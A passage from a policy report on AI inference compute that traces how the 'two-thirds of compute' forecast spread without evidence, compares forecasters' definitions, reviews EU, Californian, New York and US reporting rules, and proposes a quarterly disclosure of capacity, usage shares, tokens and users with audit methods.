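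People can also copy a derived figure without its assumptions. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Monthly API Calls* lists 260 billion calls a month. Its editors divided OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute by an assumed 1,000 tokens per call, and they note in their own check that OpenAI never gave a tokens-per-call figure. At about 6,400 tokens per request, the average on OpenRouter in late 2025, the result would be 40 billion calls a month.

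### Where the two-thirds claim comes from

A widely repeated claim is that inference takes about two thirds of AI compute. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in its outlook for 2026 that inference would account for "roughly two-thirds of all compute" that year, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025.

Deloitte's endnote for that sentence cites only the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an opinion piece by Rodrigo Liang. He is chief executive of SambaNova, whose chips Deloitte lists among those optimised for inference. Liang wrote that training outweighed inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023, that an "emerging consensus" expected them to be equal in 2025, and that inference would then lead "by an ever-widening margin". He gave no data for these claims. Deloitte's figures for 2023 and 2025 match his, but he did not mention two thirds, so Deloitte's figure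 for 2026 appears to be its own.

The piece is also careless with numbers. Liang puts New York City's electricity use at both 55 terawatt-hours a year and about 10,000 gigawatt-hours a day. The annual figure equals about 150 gigawatt-hours a day, so the daily figure is about 66 times too large to match it.

The claim became firmer with repetition. Deloitte dropped "roughly" in its press release, *2026 Technology, Media & Telecommunications Predictions*, and wrote that inference "will make up two-thirds of AI compute by 2026". Briefly's *CES 2026* (2026), a digest of a Computerworld story, attributes the number to "industry estimates". In March, Business Today (2026) reported it as Deloitte's without mentioning Liang. A reader who found all of these might think several analysts had reached the same result.

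### Whether two-thirds could be right

Liang counted "workloads" and Deloitte counted "compute", but neither defined its term. Two thirds could therefore refer to jobs, spending, electricity or operations, and each would be a different claim.

It is also unclear what Deloitte counts as inference. The firm describes post-training as a mix of training and inference, and cites an estimate that all of a model's post-training takes 30 times the compute of its original training. If all post-training counts as inference, inference makes up 97 per cent of the total before anyone uses the model. If it all counts as training, serving users must take 62 times the compute of the original training for inference to reach two thirds of the total.

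The claim does not fit what is known about the leading developers. Inference took at most about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and one estimate from Anthropic's share filing puts it below a third of that company's compute bill in the first half of 2026. But Deloitte was describing all AI compute, and the five largest frontier developers used only about 38 per cent of the running total at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's assumption of a one-quarter installation delay. If 45 per cent of their compute went to inference, the rest of the world would have to devote 80 per cent to it:

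(0.67 − 0.38 × 0.45) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.80

That is possible, because recommendation systems and companies running open-weight models may do far more inference than training, though nobody has measured it. The two-thirds figure is an industry-wide forecast that may turn out to be right, but it is a poor input for an estimate of any one developer.

### What other forecasters count

Forecasts of when inference overtakes training range from 2024 to 2033. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts parity in 2024. The property company JLL says in its *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* that inference could take the lead in 2027, while ABI Research's *Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033* gives 2033. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* puts inference ahead by 2030, and steady growth between its figures would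 put the crossover in about 2026. A Barclays forecast from late 2024, reposted by Longport, gives inference a much higher share in 2026 than most of these forecasts imply.

| Forecaster | What it counts | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | "Compute", undefined | 50% in 2025, 67% in 2026 |
| Barclays | Computing demand for generative AI | Over 70% in 2026 |
| Futurum Group | Dollars spent on managed AI services | 59% in 2025, 72% in 2030 |
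| McKinsey | Gigawatts of data-centre demand for AI | 48% in 2025, 60% in 2030 |
| ABI Research | Gigawatts of cloud capacity | 56% in 2035 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each forecaster includes. Futurum Group puts the whole market for managed training at $16.3 billion in 2025. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development that year, and Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training. Those two amounts would leave $1.6 billion for everyone else, so Futurum Group must be leaving out most of what AI developers spend on their own research. Its inference share covers services that cloud companies sell to other businesses.

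ABI Research also seems to cover only a small part of the market. It expects inference to grow by 42 per cent a year to 46 gigawatts in 2035. Working back ten years at that rate gives 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, which is less than OpenAI's fleet. McKinsey's figure for 2025 is 20.9 gigawatts. Averaging the two forecasts would produce a share that doesn't correspond to any defined market.

Inference's percentage share also depends on the total it is measured against. McKinsey's 93.3 gigawatts for inference in 2030 is 60 per cent of AI demand but 43 per cent of all data-centre demand, and the text beside the chart gives the second share as 30 to 40 per cent. Barclays put inference at over 70 per cent of computing demand and also at 4.5 times training, which would be 82 per cent of the two combined.

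Such forecasts can reappear in policy documents as if they were independent evidence. A UK government annex on computing needs warns that generative-AI inference could make up as much as 62 per cent of the country's computing demand by 2035. That figure comes from the upper end of a set of scenarios, and because the annex draws on McKinsey projections, it does not independently confirm McKinsey's forecast.

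### A checklist for any published figure

- Find the first source, and check that the number is in it.
- Establish the unit: dollars, chips, power capacity, energy, operations or tokens.
- Establish whose compute it covers, and what total the share is a share of.
- Note the period it describes and the date someone produced it. A forecast does not become a measurement when its year arrives.
- Ask where the figure puts reinforcement learning, synthetic data, internal agents and free users.
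- If someone derived the number, repeat the calculation and change the least certain assumption.
- Consider whether the publisher sells something that the figure would promote.
- Compare it with a limit from different evidence, such as the size of the fleet, the power supply or total spending.
- Count estimates that share a source as one.

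## What reporting rules require and what further data to ask for

Estimates of inference compute and usage often depend on numbers that nobody has published. Several governments now require AI developers to report on their models, but none of the main rules makes them publish their inference compute or token counts. Officials can request only one inference figure under these rules, and it describes a test task.

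| Rule | Inference data | Usage data | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Compute for one test task | No regular reports | Authorities, on request |
| California's SB 53 | None | Intended uses only | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None in its disclosure statement | None in its disclosure statement | State financial regulator |
| US securities law | Sometimes part of a cost line | Whatever the company chooses to give | The public |
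| Official electricity statistics | Energy use of whole data centres | None | The public, as totals |

### The EU AI Act and its documentation form

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, apart from some open-source ones, must keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption. If they do not know this figure, they can base it on the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

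The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a form for documenting models. One item is the number of FLOP the model needs for a test task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. If a provider enters 2 × 10^16 for that task, the model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and has about 100 billion active parameters, provided attention adds little. Knowing this for OpenAI's models would narrow the range of the demand estimate for the end of 2025 from 18-fold to about 10-fold. The form does not cover how often the model is run, because its drafters limited the item to what depends on the model alone. Each provider also chooses its own test task, which makes the figures harder to compare.

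Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can obtain this figure. They must state a legal basis and a purpose when they request it, and they must keep it confidential. The code encourages providers to consider publishing what they document but does not require them to.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to delete the item, arguing that the Act covers only compute used to develop a model. The drafters kept the item and tied it to the Act's energy consumption requirement, which they read as including inference.

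Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that have not signed can show in other ways that they meet the Act's documentation duty. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission page, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk when its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. But the annex does not require regular reporting of these numbers.

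### State laws and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists what a developer must publish with each new model: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The list does not include user numbers, tokens or inference compute.

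These large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The law does not require them to include how much computing power runs internal agents, though that figure would fit well there because computing power limits how much work the agents can do.

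New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert, dates the final amendments to 27 March 2026. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as the company's identity, contact details and ownership. The department could perhaps ask for more later, because the amended act gives it broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

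The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and, as Caputo describes, to data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Its thresholds would have helped officials find large clusters, but not learn how much of the clusters' time went to serving customers.

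### Company filings and electricity statistics

Securities law has produced more public evidence on inference than any of the AI laws. US companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited annual accounts and quarterly updates, which is why Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure cost is public. No securities rule specifically requires a company to divide that cost between research and serving customers, or to report tokens. Companies choose which usage figures to give investors and can stop giving them, as Google seems to have done with its company-wide token total. In its guidance, the US securities regulator asks companies that report such measures to define them and explain any change in method. Token counts would therefore be more useful if companies reported them in filings instead of speeches.

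EU rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year. The European Commission publishes national totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Ireland's statistics office publishes the total metered electricity consumption of the country's data centres. Neither of these official sources separates AI from web hosting or file storage, or inference from training. They can rule out an estimate that implies more electricity than a country's data centres used, but only a very wrong estimate would fail that test.

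### What providers already record

Lawmakers could ask for much better data without making companies build new measuring systems. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* described twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and rated how close each is to being practical. It found that fifteen of them rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. These are the ones most relevant to measuring inference:

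| Mechanism | What it records or proves | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Input, output and reasoning tokens for each request | Deployable now |
| Cache accounting | Tokens read from stored results | Deployable now |
| Regional monitoring | The region that handled the request | Deployable now |
| Account identity | The customer who sent it | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Which of a model's experts the request used | 2 to 3 years |
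| Attestation by isolated hardware | That a particular model produced the answer | 2 to 3 years |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | That a stated computation produced the answer | 5 to 10 years |
| Energy monitoring | Energy for each request | Speculative |

Providers keep token records because they bill by the token. Anthropic's API returns separate counts with each answer for new input, output, reasoning, cache-write and cache-read tokens. OpenAI, Google and Amazon also count reasoning and cached tokens. A developer could add up these records to produce quarterly API totals. Subscription apps do not bill by the token, but Google's company-wide totals show that a developer can count tokens from these apps too.

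The rating for energy is too pessimistic for quarterly reporting because it applies to the energy of a single request, which none of the four providers reports to customers. A quarterly total would be much easier to produce.

A "deployable" rating means only that the technology exists. Outsiders may still be unable to trust the results. The study also rated how well each mechanism withstands attempts to defeat it, including by the company that operates the model. It did not rate token accounting adequate against a dishonest operator of any size, because the operator runs the counter. A second person checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed with five and differed by one step on the other two, so the ratings are reasonable judgements rather than precise measurements.

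### A minimal quarterly disclosure

Five items of data would fill most of the gaps in the estimates for OpenAI and its rivals. The table shows what an imaginary developer might report for each in a 90-day quarter.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Average compute capacity | 1 million H100-equivalents, with the number of each type of chip |
| Shares of that capacity | Research 45%, external service 40%, internal use 5%, idle 10% |
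| Tokens served to outside users on that capacity | 1.7 quadrillion new input, 4 quadrillion cached, 0.2 quadrillion output, 0.1 quadrillion reasoning |
| Active users | 500 million people, and 2 million API accounts |
| Share served through partner clouds | 10% of all tokens |

Capacity should be averaged over the quarter because the tokens accumulate throughout it. A reader who knew the number of each type of chip could use those chips' benchmark results to estimate how many agents the fleet could run.

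The shares would replace the most disputed number in the field. Research would include reinforcement-learning attempts and synthetic data, and internal use would cover staff and their agents running finished models. Forecasters need a separate figure for internal use to judge how much AI contributes to AI research. Idle time needs its own share because a company could otherwise count it under whichever use it preferred. In this example, that could raise external service from 40 to 50 per cent.

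Tokens have to be divided by kind because two-thirds of this developer's tokens are cached and take little arithmetic. Dividing the external-service capacity by the other 2 quadrillion gives the rated computing power behind each new or generated token:

400,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ÷ (2 × 10^15 tokens) ≈ 3.1 × 10^12 operations per token

An outsider could use this ratio to convert tokens into chips without guessing the model's size or the utilisation, the two least certain inputs in the demand estimate. The ratio would not determine either of them, because it would fit both a model with 50 billion active parameters at 3 per cent utilisation and one with 300 billion at 19 per cent.

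*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, is the best starting point for counting users. It proposes counting the registered users who send more than a set number of requests to a model in a set period, such as a month. The minimum should be above one, to exclude people who try a model once. Where an app does not require registration, providers would count internet addresses instead. They would count API accounts separately and send the counts to a regulator every month.

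Röttger and colleagues considered two ways to avoid relying on providers. They rejected downloads, search volume and press mentions because these measure popularity rather than use, and surveys because respondents often do not know which model they are using. Their method counts each model's users separately, whereas a company-wide figure has to count each account only once.

The last item covers requests that partners such as Microsoft or Amazon serve on chips the developer cannot reassign. The imaginary developer's own chips processed 6 quadrillion tokens, so if partners served 10 per cent of the total, its models processed about 6.7 quadrillion. Without this item, a developer that moved customers to a partner's cloud would appear to be losing business.

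### How an auditor could check the figures

| Item | Records to check | What an auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Chip invoices, cloud contracts, power meters | Chips that have arrived but are not yet running |
| Shares | Logs of which job ran on which chip | Jobs with the wrong label |
| Tokens | Customers' bills, API revenue | Errors in counts for free and subscription use |
| Active users | Account and request logs | People with several accounts |
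| Partner share | The developer's and the partner's records | Differences in how the two companies count |

Capacity is the easiest to check, since the chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers keep their own records. Paid API tokens are nearly as easy to check, because an auditor can multiply the tokens of each kind by their prices and compare the total with API revenue, which financial auditors already examine. Customers would also complain if a provider billed them for too many tokens. Free and subscription tokens have no such check, but the auditor could send test requests of known length and see whether the company's logs record them correctly.

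An auditor could check the shares by sampling. If the auditor picked 400 chip-hours at random and found out what each was used for, the estimated share for external service would usually be within 5 percentage points of the true share. The hard part is finding out what each chip-hour was used for, because the auditor would have to trace where the answers went, which requires access to the company's systems and staff.

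### Objections from developers

The strongest objection is that the figures would expose costs. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the imaginary developer's 400,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.7 billion a quarter, or 86 cents per million new and generated tokens. Outsiders could use that to roughly estimate its margin. This would matter more to a private company, since a listed one already reveals a good deal about its margins.

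Delaying publication would reduce the harm from disclosure. The prices customers paid on OpenRouter fell so fast in 2026 that a figure from two quarters ago would be of little use for estimating what a developer could charge now. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the number of users or the research share, since neither reveals what a token costs to serve.

Reporting these totals raises no serious privacy objection, unlike inspecting individual requests, which *Beyond Training* compares to communications surveillance. Small categories still need some care, because a partner share that comes from only one cloud company reveals part of that company's business. The developer could round such figures.

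Reporting should take large developers little extra work. They already count tokens, and Röttger and colleagues expect that most providers already track users. Assigning chip time to purposes would be harder, especially for Google and Meta, whose laboratories share chips with other products. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving small-scale computing out of any such rules. SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt most start-ups, but also a well-funded laboratory with few sales.

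Companies could also game the definitions. A developer might serve an answer to a customer, train its next model on that answer and count the chip time as research. A rule that classifies each job by its purpose at the time it ran would prevent this. When a company changes a definition, it should publish the old and new figures side by side for at least two quarters. Companies would be more tempted to relabel if a law attached duties to one of the numbers. Röttger and colleagues suggest starting the reports several months before setting any threshold, which would also give regulators some honest figures for later comparison.

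Security is a good reason to leave out chip locations, and none of the five items requires them. A sudden rise in the research share could also alert rivals or foreign governments to a large training run. Publishing the shares a quarter late would make the figures less useful to them, but also to a regulator who wants to know about the run while it is happening.

### Who should see the figures

| Form of release | What outside researchers could do | What they could not do |
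|---|---|---|
| Exact and public | Check estimates and compare companies | Confirm the figures without an audit |
| Public after a delay | Test their methods on past quarters | Know the current position |
| Public in bands | Rule out estimates that are far off | Detect changes within a band |
| Industry totals | Estimate worldwide demand | Say anything about one developer |
| Confidential, to a regulator | Very little, unless the regulator publishes findings | Check or use the figures |

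The faster fleets grow, the more a delay matters. At the growth rates estimated for OpenAI in 2025, a capacity figure would be 25 to 31 per cent too low after a quarter, and too low by a factor of three to four and a half after a year. Researchers could still use either figure to find out which of their methods had worked.

Bands are useful only if they are narrow. Suppose a developer disclosed a capacity of 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents and an inference share of 40 to 50 per cent. Its inference compute would be between 400,000 and 750,000 H100-equivalents, a range almost as wide as the existing estimate for OpenAI. If the developer instead rounded capacity to the nearest 100,000 and the share to the nearest 5 per cent, entries of 1.2 million and 45 per cent would give a range of 490,000 to 590,000. The EU's documentation form has a band that is too wide. Companies that build on a model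 get only a range for its total parameters, and the top range is everything above 1 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would both fall in that range.

Industry totals keep individual companies' figures private only if enough companies contribute. If a total covered two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Totals also hide differences in method, as China's national token count does.

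Confidential reports are the easiest for companies to accept, and they would let a regulator see exact figures within weeks and order an audit. But outside researchers would still have to work from leaks and power figures, and they could not tell whether the regulator had misunderstood a number. Public figures would let other people find such mistakes.

The best arrangement would combine two of these forms. Developers would send exact figures to a regulator soon after each quarter and publish rounded ones a quarter later, using the same definitions for both. The regulator could then confirm that the public figures match the private ones. Even if tokens were rounded to two significant figures and shares to the nearest 5 per cent, rivals could roughly estimate a developer's costs, so companies would probably resist publishing token counts the most. If they refused to publish them, outsiders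 could calculate how much computing power goes to inference from the capacity and shares, but would have to keep estimating how many tokens it produces.
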